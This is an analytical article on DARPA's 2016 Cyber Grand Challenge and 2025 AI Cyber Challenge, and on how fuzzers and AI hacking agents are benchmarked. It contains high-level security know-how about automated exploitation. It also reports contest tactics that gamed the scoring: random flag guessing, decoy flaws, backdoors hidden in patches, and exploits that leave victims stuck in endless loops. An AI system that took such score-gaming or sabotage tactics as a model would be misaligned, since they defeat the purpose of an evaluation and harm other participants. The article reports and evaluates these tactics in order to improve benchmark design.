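The final ranking is a poor guide to which system was best at attacking. Xandra came second after exploiting four services, while Crspy exploited six and came last. Mechanical Phish exploited the most services and had the fewest of its own breached, but finished third. DARPA's main goal was automated defence, so the scoring was not necessarily a mistake, but Mayhem's first place does not show that it was the best at writing exploits. Comparisons of attack performance also depend on the measure used. In the first 49 rounds, Mayhem exploited ten services to Mechanical Phish's six, but Mechanical Phish captured more flags.

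At the time, Mayhem's Twitter account joked that "the only winning move is not to play", a line from the film *WarGames*. The blogger fuzyll (2016) checked this against the scoring data that DARPA had released and found that a system that did nothing would have scored 258,500 points, enough for third place and $750,000.

Team Shellphish did a similar calculation and got 255,678 points, also enough for third. It assumed, more harshly, that once anyone had exploited a service, the idle system would lose security points on it in every later round. Both estimates could be too high, since some PoVs may have failed because every rival had already patched the flaw, and those would have worked on an unpatched copy. Team Shellphish doubts that many PoVs failed this way, since Mayhem patched only ten programs.

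Mayhem came close to testing the idea. It captured its last flag in round 49 and was offline for most of the rest of the final. According to fuzyll's table, it scored 125,028 points from round 50 to the end, 46% of its total. An idle system would have earned 125,300 in those rounds, and Xandra, which finished second, earned 126,566. Mayhem won because of the earlier rounds, when it scored nearly 12,000 points more than an idle system would have.

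*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), a survey of ways to evaluate cyber defences, uses the do-nothing result to warn that reducing security to one number can encourage bad security. Fuzyll, by contrast, considers the design sound and argues that an idle system did well because the problem was hard and the real systems were incomplete.

The numbers partly support fuzyll's argument. By fuzyll's count, an idle system would have lost 25,900 points to rivals' attacks. A system that replaced all 82 services once would have lost at most 16,400 points in lost rounds. Perfect, early patches could therefore have saved more points than they lost, even for a system that patched everything, but the actual patches were imperfect and sometimes too late.

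Still, dropping the authors' PoVs greatly raised the score a system could get by doing nothing. If those PoVs had breached every unpatched service in every round, an idle system would have scored only 142,200 points, far below last place. Price and colleagues accept that using them in the final might have encouraged more defence and better shown how well the systems could patch.

In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), Mike Walker, who ran the programme, called the event "clear proof of principle" that fast, scalable automated defence was possible. The final showed that machines could find, exploit and patch flaws in unfamiliar programs without help. But the total score measured how well a system played this game, which included guessing how strong its rivals were and when to risk a patch. A system attacking a browser or an office network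 would face a full operating system, standard mitigations and far larger programs, and the score did not measure whether it could succeed there.

### How contestants played the rules

Some of the contestants' tactics had little to do with finding or fixing flaws. Failed attacks carried no penalty, and a system could launch a PoV up to ten times a round against each rival's copy of a service. One team's system guessed at the secret data whenever it had no working attack, and one guess was right. The secret data filled a 4,096-byte page, so a random four-byte guess had roughly one chance in a million of matching four consecutive bytes somewhere in it. Over the whole final, a system that guessed at every opportunity would have had about an 8% chance of guessing correctly at least once. The guessing also hurt the team at least twice, when its system replaced a working attack with a guess.

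Another team put a decoy flaw into most of its replacements. The flaw was easy to find and seemed easy to exploit, but the program could never reach it on the contest's hardware. Several rivals wasted attacks on it. Multiple teams also hid back doors in their patches to punish any rival that copied them, but no rival copied one during the final. The organisers had hoped that sharing patches would lead systems to find mistakes in one another's work, but they found no case of a system exploiting a flaw that a rival had introduced by accident.

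The organisers wanted patches that corrected the specific flaw, and they hoped penalising extra memory and processor time would discourage general-purpose defences. But the services were so small that a single extra page of memory could reduce the availability score to zero. To avoid this, the organisers padded each program with an unnecessary document and a calculation that ran over it. Teams learned to strip out the padding and use the freed resources for general defences. Many replacement programs used fewer resources than the originals.

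Time was especially hard to measure. The organisers used wall time, or elapsed clock time, to judge how much a network filter slowed a service. Many services finished so quickly that tiny network delays looked like serious slowdowns. Price and colleagues got repeatable measurements only after they had moved all their equipment to another operating system and tuned it carefully. Most teams avoided filters, some because they could not predict the penalty. One team exploited the rule by having its successful attacks leave the victim's computer running an endless loop, which could also slow the victim's other services.

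The measurements were also slightly uneven. Before any system could have patched a service, all seven copies were identical and should have received the same availability score, but Team Shellphish found that the averages ranged from 0.9824 for its own system to 0.9985 for Jima. This 1.6-percentage-point gap could not have changed the winner, but it exceeded the 1.1% between third and fourth place. Later, after Mechanical Phish patched one service, the measured performance of all its other patched services fell sharply. It withdrew those patches, and its score dropped from 2,792 points in round 39 to 1,048 in round 40.

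Price and colleagues advise designers of such contests to red-team the scoring by looking for ways to score well without doing what the contest is meant to encourage. They suggest working out the results for imaginary teams that do nothing, only attack, only defend, or mix strategies at random. The organisers had done much of this. The organisers' own example gives an idle system 2 points out of 4 when its rival is also idle. But they lacked a good forecast of how seldom attacks would succeed, so designers should repeat the exercise with weak contestants as well as strong ones.

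Their other main advice is to make measurements reproducible, so that replaying a round with the same inputs gives the same scores. They generated all random numbers from known starting values and adjusted the formula where a measurement still varied too much. They would also avoid wall time and tell contestants exactly what they are measuring. Before the final, teams could only infer the performance rules from short practice games, and some got them wrong. In DARPA's successor contest, the systems worked independently on the organisers' programs instead of attacking one another's (*ATLANTIS*, 2025).

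### Mayhem against human teams

Mayhem's prize included an invitation to the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, the hacking conference next door. It competed there the day after the final, against 14 of the world's best human teams. Walker told DARPA (2016) that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking."

Mayhem finished last with 72,047 points, according to the contest's organisers, LegitBS (2016). The team in 14th place scored 73,368, and the winner, PPP, scored 113,555. LegitBS added that Mayhem had moved ahead of human teams many times during the game. Brumley, who headed ForAllSecure and mentored PPP, says it was beating some teams on two of the three days. The small gap between Mayhem and the 14th-place team is hard to interpret without knowing what an idle team would have scored.

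The match did not test Mayhem and the human players on equal terms, as several participants told Vamosi on *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, a ForAllSecure production. The organisers had adapted the game to the format of the Cyber Grand Challenge, which helped Mayhem because the human players had to learn an operating system that it could already handle. The difficulty of the programs hurt Mayhem, though. One player recalled that the game had about a dozen very hard ones, whereas most of those in the all-machine final had been easy or moderately difficult.

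The game's records of network traffic also had the sender and receiver reversed. The human players noticed and swapped them back, but Mayhem could not interpret the data. Alex Rebert, its team captain, spent much of a night during the competition fixing the problem. Mayhem then found a few more crashes, so the final result includes some human help.

Mayhem surprised its opponents at least once. George Hotz, a well-known hacker playing for PPP, had found a bug he thought would be annoying to exploit. While he was still working on it, Mayhem attacked PPP through the same bug. Its exploit took several stages, so it was an exception to Heelan's complaint that such systems could only rework a crashing input.

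Shellphish's human team also played and came tenth. According to the podcast, the tenth-place team had brought its own machine from the Cyber Grand Challenge to work alongside its human players. Rebert said it is hard to tell whether the people or the system deserve the credit for a hybrid team's results.

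## How fuzzers are benchmarked

The Cyber Grand Challenge held its final only once, so nobody knows how much luck affected the ranking. Researchers who build fuzzers can repeat their experiments as often as their computers allow, but many have not done so. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) examined 32 papers that proposed better fuzzing methods and found problems with the experiments in every one. To see whether such problems lead to wrong conclusions, they used more than 50,000 hours of processor time to compare AFL, the fuzzer inside Driller, with a modified version called AFLFast.

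People use fuzzers to find bugs, but counting bugs takes a lot of work, so some researchers have counted crashes or measured how much of a program's code the fuzzer runs. Others test fuzzers on programs with known bugs, either planted or reintroduced from earlier versions, and record how many the fuzzer finds and how long it takes.

### One bug, four "unique" crashes

Almost any overlong caption will crash the photo viewer, so a fuzzer can produce thousands of crashing files from that one bug. Deduplication means grouping crashes by cause. AFL does this automatically by comparing the paths inputs take through the program. It counts a crash as unique if its path includes a branch that no earlier crash took, or lacks one that every earlier crash took.

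Suppose the viewer makes three harmless checks before it copies the caption, and a fuzzer finds these five files, all with captions that are too long:

| File | Picture | Thumbnail | Date | New branch | "Unique" crash? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colour | Yes | Yes | All (first crash) | Yes |
| 2 | Grey | Yes | Yes | Grey | Yes |
| 3 | Colour | No | Yes | No thumbnail | Yes |
| 4 | Colour | Yes | No | No date | Yes |
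| 5 | Grey | No | No | None | No |

AFL would report four unique crashes from one bug, and with a hundred such checks it could report as many as 101. Repairing the program gives a more accurate count. All five files stop crashing once the viewer rejects long captions, so they must share a cause.

Klees and colleagues applied this test to cxxfilt, a small tool that decodes names in compiled programs. They built 812 successive versions and ran 57,142 "unique" crashing inputs on each. Nine bug fixes stopped nearly all the crashes. The 57,142 figure exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it combines many runs and AFL removed duplicates only within each run. But even the median AFLFast run reported about 1,400 unique crashes, and no run found more than eight of the nine bugs.

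Such inflation can also distort comparisons between fuzzers. AFLFast reported far more unique crashes than AFL on cxxfilt, and the difference was almost certainly not due to chance. But it found only slightly more bugs per run, and that difference could have been luck.

Another common method, stack hashing, groups crashes by the last few functions that were active when the program failed. It sorted the same crashes into 595 groups, which is much closer to nine but still far too many. About 16% of the groups also contained crashes from more than one bug. One bug caused only two crashes, and both were grouped with crashes from other bugs. A researcher who kept one crash per group could have discarded both and missed the bug.

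### Planted and natural bugs

If researchers know in advance which bugs a program contains, they can check which one each input triggers. Collecting real bugs is slow, and one team needed about six months to document 14. *LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016) plants bugs automatically instead. The tool runs a program on an ordinary file and tracks where each byte goes, looking for bytes that the program reads but hardly uses. It then adds code that makes a later memory operation go wrong if four of those bytes have a particular value. Ordinary files still work, and every planted bug comes with an input that triggers it.

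LAVA-M is a collection of four small Linux programs with 2,265 planted bugs. Given five hours per program, a well-known fuzzer found 16 of the bugs and a symbolic execution tool found 27, with only two in common. These low figures depend heavily on how the bugs are triggered. In a separate set of bugs, the fuzzer found none of those that required one exact four-byte value, but 79% of those that any of about two million values would trigger.

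Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020), in *Magma*, later ran seven fuzzers on LAVA-M. In the tool that held 2,136 of the bugs, AFL++ found 819 and honggfuzz found 750, while none of the other five found more than one. So much code had been planted in this tool that only about 5% of it was original working code. LAVA-M strongly favoured fuzzers with special features for matching exact values, which gave AFL++ an 800-fold lead. When the same team tested real bugs, AFL++ and AFL performed about equally well on most programs.

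Planted bugs can be more realistic than this. *FIXREVERTER* (2022) describes a tool that finds code resembling a typical bug fix and undoes the fix. Planting bugs also remains practical for contests, and DARPA did so again in its AI Cyber Challenge. But Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues doubted that their method could ever plant logic errors or cryptographic flaws, so a fuzzer's high score on their bugs is weak evidence that it can find those kinds.

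Magma uses natural bugs, meaning ones that programmers made by accident. It takes current versions of seven widely used programs and puts back 118 old bugs that had been fixed. A small check next to each bug records whether the fuzzer reaches the bug, by running the faulty code, and whether it triggers the bug, by meeting the conditions for the fault. Because some bugs cause no crash, Magma separately tests whether an error detector notices the fault.

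Every fuzzer reached one bug in the encryption library OpenSSL within about ten seconds, but triggering it took up to 20 hours on average. The team wrote the checks without branches because many fuzzers search for new branches, and an ordinary "if" statement beside each bug would have drawn them toward it.

In ten 24-hour runs per fuzzer and program, the seven fuzzers together triggered 43 of the 118 bugs (36%), and no single fuzzer triggered more than 37. The team had a triggering input for only 54 of the bugs, and nobody had shown that the other 64 could be triggered. The fuzzers triggered about 80% of those 54. Because the team used fuzzers to show that some of the 54 could be triggered, this smaller set may favour bugs that fuzzers can find.

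Natural bugs in a benchmark also need maintenance. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57 of a later set of 138 bugs could no longer be reinserted unchanged because the programs had changed. The maintainers adapted most of these bugs and retired 11.

### Code coverage as a substitute

Researchers can measure code coverage even when a fuzzer finds no bugs. Google's FuzzBench, launched in 2020 and described by Metzman and colleagues in a 2021 paper, uses coverage as its main score. Google supplies the computers and runs competing fuzzers under the same conditions on open-source programs that their own maintainers prepared for fuzzing. Coverage is useful because a fuzzer cannot find a bug in code it never runs. But a fuzzer can run the faulty code and still miss the bug, as the OpenSSL bug shows.

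In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) tested how well coverage works as a substitute for counting bugs. They ran each of ten fuzzers on 24 programs 20 times, for 23 hours each time. Software sorted the resulting 341,595 bug reports into 409 groups, which two engineers reduced by hand to 235 bugs. Coverage and bugs found had an average correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect, but the fuzzer rankings based on each measure agreed only moderately, at 0.50.

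The high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team calculated it over the course of each run, and both totals can only rise during a run. Someone choosing between two fuzzers needs to know which is better. Even where the fuzzers differed by a statistically significant amount on both measures, the measures usually disagreed on which was better for 10 to 20% of programs.

This disagreement could mean that coverage is a poor measure or that bug counts are unreliable. In 2026, Madadi, Lee and colleagues, in *In Bugs We Trust?*, investigated the second possibility. They split a benchmark's programs into two random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and calculated how well the rankings agreed:

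agreement = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of fuzzers and d is the difference between a fuzzer's two ranks. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones average 0. If four fuzzers finish in the order A, B, C, D on one half and B, A, D, C on the other, every d is 1, and agreement is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. The team averaged the result over up to 10,000 splits.

| Measure on one half | Measure on the other half | FuzzBench | Magma |
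|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs | Bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage | Bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Ranking fuzzers by coverage gives steadier results than ranking them by bugs found, but a steady ranking can still be wrong about bugs. On FuzzBench, a ranking by coverage better predicted which fuzzers would find the most bugs on other programs than a ranking by bugs did. On Magma, a benchmark designed for counting bugs, coverage did no better than bug counts. A bug count from a single program is nearly useless for ranking fuzzers, because the agreement between one FuzzBench program and another was only 0.07.

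### Luck, time and starting files

Because fuzzing is random, two runs of the same fuzzer can give very different results. When Klees and colleagues tested the program nm, one AFL run produced just over 1,200 crashes and one AFLFast run produced about 800. Over 30 runs each, however, the medians were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast, so comparing only those two single runs would have favored the wrong fuzzer. Of the 32 papers in the survey, 17 did not report the number of runs, and Klees and colleagues believe that each of these used only one.

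A difference in averages can also be due to chance. On gif2png, an image converter, AFLFast's median was 51 crashes and AFL's was 39, but the difference was not statistically significant even with 30 runs each. Klees and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one fuzzer's runs tend to rank above the other's more than chance would explain.

When fuzzers are run only a few times, one can outperform an equally good one by luck. Suppose two equally good fuzzers run three times each, with no ties. The top three of the six runs can be any of 20 equally likely combinations, and in two of these all three runs come from the same fuzzer. All of one fuzzer's runs therefore beat all of the other's 10% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit for significance. With five runs each, the chance of this falls to 2 in 252, or 0.8%. Böhme and colleagues found little benefit in going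 beyond 20 runs per fuzzer and program.

The winner can also change with the time limit. On nm with one set of starting files, AFLFast led AFL by four crashes to none after six hours, but AFL led 14 to 8 after 24 hours, and both differences were statistically significant. In Magma's tests on real bugs, honggfuzz was the fastest in 24-hour runs, but over seven days MOPT-AFL triggered 11 bugs that honggfuzz never did.

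A measure of how long a fuzzer takes to find a bug has to account for runs that fail to find it. Suppose one fuzzer finds a bug after two hours in one run out of ten, and another finds it after six hours in all ten. Averaging only the successful runs makes the first look three times as fast. Hazimeh and colleagues instead used survival analysis, a method from medical research that estimates the chance that a bug is still undiscovered after a given time. It includes each failed run as one in which the bug was still undiscovered at the time limit.

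Starting files can affect results even more than time. On nm, AFLFast found a median of 1,239 crashes and AFL found 448 when both started with an empty file. When they started with a small valid file, the medians were 24 and 23. Klees and colleagues acknowledge that such gaps might shrink if they counted bugs instead of crashes, but most papers did not describe their starting files well enough for anyone to check their effect.

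In *SoK* (2024), Schloegel and colleagues reviewed 150 fuzzing papers published from 2018 onward and found that many still ignored the earlier guidance on statistical tests. They also tried to reproduce the claims of eight papers and could not fully confirm them.

Each new bug usually takes more machine time to find than the last. *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) found that twice as many machines can find the same bugs in half the time, but that finding linearly more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines. If a program's six bugs take 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 machine-hours to find, one machine finds four of them in a day, two machines find five, and four machines find all six. A lead of one bug may therefore represent twice as much searching.

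### Applying this to AI agents

Language-model agents also vary from run to run, so testing them requires the same care. Ground truth means tying each success to a particular flaw. For instance, if an agent's task is to reproduce a known crash, the tester can also run the agent's input on the repaired program. If the input still causes a crash, it has probably triggered a different flaw.

Repeated runs matter most for claims that an agent cannot do something. An agent that succeeds half the time will fail three tries in a row one time in eight. But more runs do not make up for too few targets, because repeating runs on the same programs cannot show whether those programs happened to suit one agent.

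Agents compared on an equal budget should have the same starting information as well as the same time and computing power. A crashing input or a patch can help an agent as much as a good starting file helps a fuzzer. Reporting results at several points in a run shows whether a longer limit would have changed the winner.

Held-out targets are ones developers have not seen while building their systems. Klees and colleagues suggest combining a fixed benchmark with a part that changes often, so that developers cannot tune their tools to all of it. *Large-Scale Automated Vulnerability Addition and the Search for Truth* (2016), by LAVA's developers, proposes supplying fresh sets of planted bugs on demand and grading the answers automatically.

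Language models make this more urgent because their training data may describe public bugs. Magma's bugs come from published reports and fixes, so a model could recall one instead of finding it. Bugs planted after a model's training avoid that problem but may be unrealistic. Newly discovered natural bugs are realistic, but they aren't a fair test of later models trained on the reports.

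## The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025

The AI Cyber Challenge was DARPA's second contest for automatic hacking systems. The organisers hid flaws in real open-source projects and also gave points for flaws that were already there. People wrote nearly all of the planted flaws by hand for the contest so that language models could not simply recall them, though they often had an old bug in mind. Seven of the 42 teams that entered reached the final, which began on 26 June 2025 and ran for about 143 hours. As in 2016, their cyber reasoning systems had to work without human help.

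Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the final's logs, scores and source code in a paper called *SoK* (not the fuzzing review of the same name). Some had built systems that competed in the contest, including the winner, and others worked for Kudu Dynamics, which helped run it. This gave them unusually good access to the data, but also a stake in how the results looked.

### New flaws in old projects

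The organisers made the final's 48 scored tasks from 24 projects, including the download tool curl, the network analyser Wireshark and the PDF library Apache PDFBox. The smallest project had 16,000 lines of code and the largest 4.9 million. Forty of the planted flaws were in C code and 23 were in Java code.

In 16 "full-scan" tasks, the flaws could be anywhere in the project, and the systems had 12 hours. In the other 32, called "delta-scan" tasks, a system received a proposed change to the code and had six hours to find what the change had broken or exposed. The changes with planted flaws were 163 to 1,407 lines long, so these tasks indicated roughly where to look.

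Each scored project also came with harnesses, small programs that feed input to one part of the software. A harness for the photo viewer might pass a file straight to the code that reads captions, without opening a window. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) counted a flaw as a vulnerability only if an input to a harness could crash the program. A PoV was an input that did so reliably.

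The organisers planted flaws in public software, so anyone could find them just by comparing the contest's copy with the original. DARPA banned such comparisons and cut the systems off from most of the internet. It also banned patches that hide a problem instead of fixing it. For example, removing every instruction that releases memory stops a program from releasing the same piece of memory twice, but no maintainer would accept that patch.

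### What one submission was worth

A PoV earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. The organisers also sent out reports from static analysis, which looks for flaws in code without running it. Some of these reports were wrong, and a system earned up to 1 point for correctly judging whether a report was right. A system could also submit a bundle, which linked two or more items (a PoV, a patch or an analysis report) that concerned the same flaw.

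PoVs, patches and assessments lost value as time passed, down to half at the deadline:

points = maximum × (0.5 + time left ÷ (2 × time allowed))

A correct bundle of a PoV and a patch earned half of their combined points, with up to 3 more if it also included the right analysis report. One wrong link turned the bundle's value negative. DARPA then added up the points for each task and multiplied them by an accuracy factor, in which r is the share of counted submissions that were accurate:

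accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Suppose a system has six hours to work on the photo viewer. After an hour and a half it submits a PoV, which earns 2 × (0.5 + 4.5 ÷ 12) = 1.75 points. A good patch after three hours earns 6 × (0.5 + 3 ÷ 12) = 4.5. Bundling the two adds half of their combined 6.25 points, or 3.125, for a total of 9.375.

If the system also submitted one useless patch, three of its four submissions would be accurate. The factor would be 1 − 0.25⁴ = 0.996, and the total would fall only to 9.34. Nine useless patches would lower r to 0.25, the factor to 0.684 and the total to 6.41. The rules therefore penalized an occasional mistake only slightly but penalized mass guessing heavily.

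In this example the PoV earns less than a fifth of the points. DARPA wanted systems that would save maintainers work, so it gave the most points for repairs. The rules also closed the biggest loophole of 2016. A system that did nothing could have finished third that year, but it would have scored zero under the new rules.

The competition checked patches more strictly than most tests do. A patch had to stop every PoV that any team or the organisers had produced for the flaw, and the program still had to pass its functional tests. A patch that blocked only the crash its own system had found could fail. Repeated PoVs did not lower a system's accuracy as redundant patches did, so every team submitted PoVs as soon as it had them.

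### Fuzzers and language models

All seven systems ran many fuzzers in parallel, and six also used language models to produce starting files for the fuzzers. The model usually wrote a short program that generated the files, which is easier than writing a file in a complicated format byte by byte.

In five systems, agents read the code and tried to write PoVs themselves. Three of these split the job between one agent that got the program to run the suspect code and another that tried to make it fail there. Magma likewise measures reaching a bug separately from triggering it.

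Some systems also passed results between the two methods. In five, the fuzzers varied inputs that the agents had written, including failed ones, to try to turn near misses into crashes. In three, the agents received data on which code the fuzzers had reached. Symbolic execution, which was very important in 2016, had almost disappeared. Only Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, still used it to find bugs.

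The teams relied on language models to very different degrees. The security company Theori built its system around agents that looked for possible bugs, then tried to prove and patch them. It earned more points for PoVs in Java than any other team. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied on fuzzing and used language models only for supporting tasks. It spent about $1,100 on models and $38,700 on computing, yet had the second-highest PoV score overall.

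Every system relied on language models for patching. A model proposed a change, and the system rebuilt the program, ran the PoV again and usually ran the project's own tests. If something failed, the model tried again with information about the failure. Team Atlanta had eight different patching agents and stopped as soon as one produced a patch that passed. Three systems could also submit patches for flaws they had not proved, but they held these back for a while because a wrong guess would lower their accuracy.

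The analysis reports were a weaker test. Eight of the 13 were correct, so a system that called them all correct would have been right about eight. The best team was right about ten and the next best about nine.

### How much the systems added to standard tools

A team could have missed a flaw because its methods were too weak or because its software had broken down. To distinguish between these causes, Zhang and colleagues ran standard tools on the same flaws under laboratory conditions.

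They first ran parallel fuzzing alone, three times for up to six hours per harness, using only harnesses that could reach a planted flaw. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted flaws: 30 of 40 in C but only 4 of 23 in Java. Java programs often expect inputs with a strict structure, and some of the Java flaws made a program hang or run out of memory, which is hard for a fuzzer to handle. A single hang can keep recurring and stop the fuzzer from reaching anything behind it.

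The contest systems together found 22 flaws that this fuzzing missed, 15 of them in delta-scan tasks. In those tasks, an agent could read the code change, work out which input the new code would mishandle, and write it. Finding other flaws required a file in a complicated format or text in a particular encoding. Zhang and colleagues give language models most of the credit, because few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways. Two teams had built fuzzers that steer toward chosen parts of the code, but they found no delta-scan flaws that the others had missed. Crediting the language models is reasonable, but it is an inference from comparing teams, because the contest did not include runs with the models switched off.

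For patching, Zhang and colleagues gave two simple agents the organisers' own PoVs and several attempts at each flaw. A basic tool from Team Atlanta's system fixed 31 flaws, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, fixed 33. Together they fixed 36 different flaws. The contest systems patched 27 of those and another 16 that neither agent had fixed.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that only applied these standard tools reliably would have finished in the top three. This probably overstates somewhat how well the tools would have done, because the fuzzer did not have to divide its time among harnesses, the patching agents did not have to find the flaws first, and a success in any of three runs counted. Still, the comparison shows that about half of the planted flaws needed no new technique, so the final largely tested how well systems could handle many large projects at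 once.

Their manual review also found that automatic tests missed many faulty patches. Among patches that passed every automatic test, 20 of Claude Code's 53 and 26 of the other agent's 57 were wrong. Some stopped the crash but left its cause in place. One patch for an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours along the edges of pictures, which the tests did not cover. The two top-scoring contest systems did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches inaccurate, though those figures come from the contest's accuracy rules and so are not strictly comparable.

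### Why Team Atlanta won

*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney's slides for the August 2025 award ceremony, breaks down the scores as follows. The accuracy penalty is the sum of the four categories minus the final total.

| Team | PoVs | Patches | Assessments | Bundles | Accuracy penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.7 | 171.1 | 6.0 | 136.4 | −0.4 | 392.8 |
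| Trail of Bits | 52.5 | 101.2 | 1.0 | 65.3 | −0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 58.1 | 110.3 | 5.0 | 53.6 | −16.3 | 210.7 |
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | 54.8 | 77.6 | 6.5 | 28.3 | −13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.9 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | −0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 11.0 | −0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 | −1.1 | 9.6 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability. Team Atlanta's system kept scoring through all seven phases of the final, while those of Trail of Bits and Theori nearly stopped partway through. The most likely cause is Wireshark, whose 47 harnesses took up about a terabyte of disk space, enough to crash a system that did not manage its storage carefully. Lacrosse's central computer ran out of memory and never recovered. Even the winning system failed silently on every task from Apache POI, a library for Office documents.

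Theori finished third, behind Trail of Bits, because of accuracy penalties. Without them, Theori would have had 227 points and Trail of Bits 220. Theori had submitted bursts of bad patches on one or two tasks, and finishing third instead of second cost it $1.5 million in prize money.

As in 2016, the total score is a poor measure of how well each team found flaws. By PoV points alone, 42-b3yond-6ug would have come second, and Trail of Bits, which came second overall, would have come fifth. 42-b3yond-6ug finished sixth because it lost most of its patch points to a bug in the code that submitted its patches.

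Some failures came from small differences between a system's checks and the organisers'. One flaw in systemd, a set of basic Linux services, caused a crash only on the second run of the same input. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some systems ran it only once, detected no crash and discarded a valid PoV. In another project, one function contained five separate overflows, and several systems' deduplication merged them into one.

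### 54 of 63, or 54 of 70?

The seven systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. At the award ceremony, Carney said 70 flaws had been planted, which made the success rates 77% and 61%. DARPA later corrected the total to 63 in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), after the administrator reviewed the contest. This raised the rates to 86% and 68%. *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, from ARPA-H, the health research agency that helped run the contest, includes the same correction.

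The share of planted flaws found should be calculated out of 63. Zhang and colleagues, working from the contest's database, list the flaws by project and get the same total. The 77% figure still cited uses the earlier count, and the systems found no more flaws between the two announcements.

DARPA's corrected article also wrongly says that teams patched 68% of "the vulnerabilities identified". The 43 patched flaws were 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 that the systems found.

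The 86% figure combines the results of seven systems, each with its own budget of up to $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. No single system did nearly as well. Team Atlanta submitted valid PoVs for 43 flaws, some of which may have been natural, so it found at most 68% of the planted ones. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fourth-placed team found 28 flaws, including six zero-days, which leaves 22 planted flaws, or 35%. These single-team figures are a better measure of what one such system can do than the combined figure.

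DARPA also compared the final with the semifinal of August 2024, in which the teams found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%). The systems surely improved, but the rise from 37% to 86% in flaws found also reflects changes to the contest. The semifinal used only five projects and gave the teams less control over their computers. It also required a system to prove a flaw before patching it, which held back systems that were better at repair than at discovery.

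### $152 for what?

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per "competition task" and compared this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay people who report flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney's slides define the figure as the cost per successful PoV, patch, assessment or bundle, rather than per whole project, so a single flaw could count as several successes.

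Even that definition seems to include repeats. The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. Dividing the total by $152 gives about 2,360 successes. But the accuracy figures of Zhang and colleagues imply only about 430 accurate submissions, excluding repeated PoVs, which would cost roughly $830 each. Repeated PoVs probably explain the difference, since Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 for a single flaw.

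The cost is much higher when calculated per flaw or per patch. The $359,000 comes to about $6,600 for each planted flaw found and $8,300 for each one patched. These figures somewhat overstate the systems' costs, because seven teams duplicated one another's work and also found natural flaws. Team Atlanta spent about $103,000 and produced 31 accurate patches, or roughly $3,300 per patch. That is more than twenty times the advertised figure, though it may still be cheap compared with a security engineer's time.

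The average time to submit a patch was 45 minutes, down from two hours in the semifinal. This average excludes the 20 planted flaws that nobody fixed. The time factor also encouraged teams to submit early.

### From a crash to a security problem

The contest used much more realistic software than its predecessor but accepted weaker proof. A plain crash, which had not counted in the 2016 final, was enough in 2025, and some of the flaws only made a program hang or use too much memory. No system had to build an exploit primitive or get past a mitigation. The results are therefore good evidence of how well the systems could find and repair flaws, but almost no evidence of how well they could exploit them.

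The results are also weaker evidence about discovery in the wild than the use of real projects suggests. Somebody had already written the harnesses, and two thirds of the tasks pointed to a particular code change. An attacker can often get similar help, since open-source projects publish their changes and many publish harnesses. But an attacker also has to know whether the faulty code is reachable in the software that people actually run, and a crash in a harness does not show that it is. On the other hand, the systems used models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, so later models might find flaws that these systems missed.

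The natural flaws are a better test of real-world value because nobody planted them for a system to find. DARPA first announced 18, six in C and 12 in Java, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with patches for 12. Of the 15 Java flaws on their list, 14 made a program run out of memory or stack space. (In Java, a "stack overflow" usually means that a function has called itself too many times, unlike the overflows that AEG exploited.) Only two of the ten C flaws were buffer overflows. Most of the natural flaws would therefore let an attacker at most shut a program down.

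The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, asked the non-profit OSTIF to handle the reports to maintainers. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* says that engineers at Ada Logics reproduced all 27 candidate bugs they tested. The bugs were therefore all real, but not all of them were security problems.

Some bugs were outside a project's threat model, the maintainers' statement of the dangers they intend to guard against. Apache POI tells users to "expect any type of Exception when processing documents", so a file that only causes an exception is not a vulnerability by the project's rules. Maintainers had already fixed other bugs by the time the engineers reproduced them, probably because new harnesses that the teams had given the projects had exposed them. In one case, Google's public fuzzing service had found the bug earlier, but the project had not yet fixed it.

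Woeste does not say how many of the 27 fell into each group, so the 27 can't be used to calculate a success rate. She names six affected projects, which contain only ten of the 25 flaws on Zhang and colleagues' list. The other 15 include all those found in POI and PDFBox. This suggests that many findings dropped out, although the two lists may not match exactly. Woeste recommends that future systems read a project's documentation and check whether its maintainers would consider a bug a security problem before reporting it.

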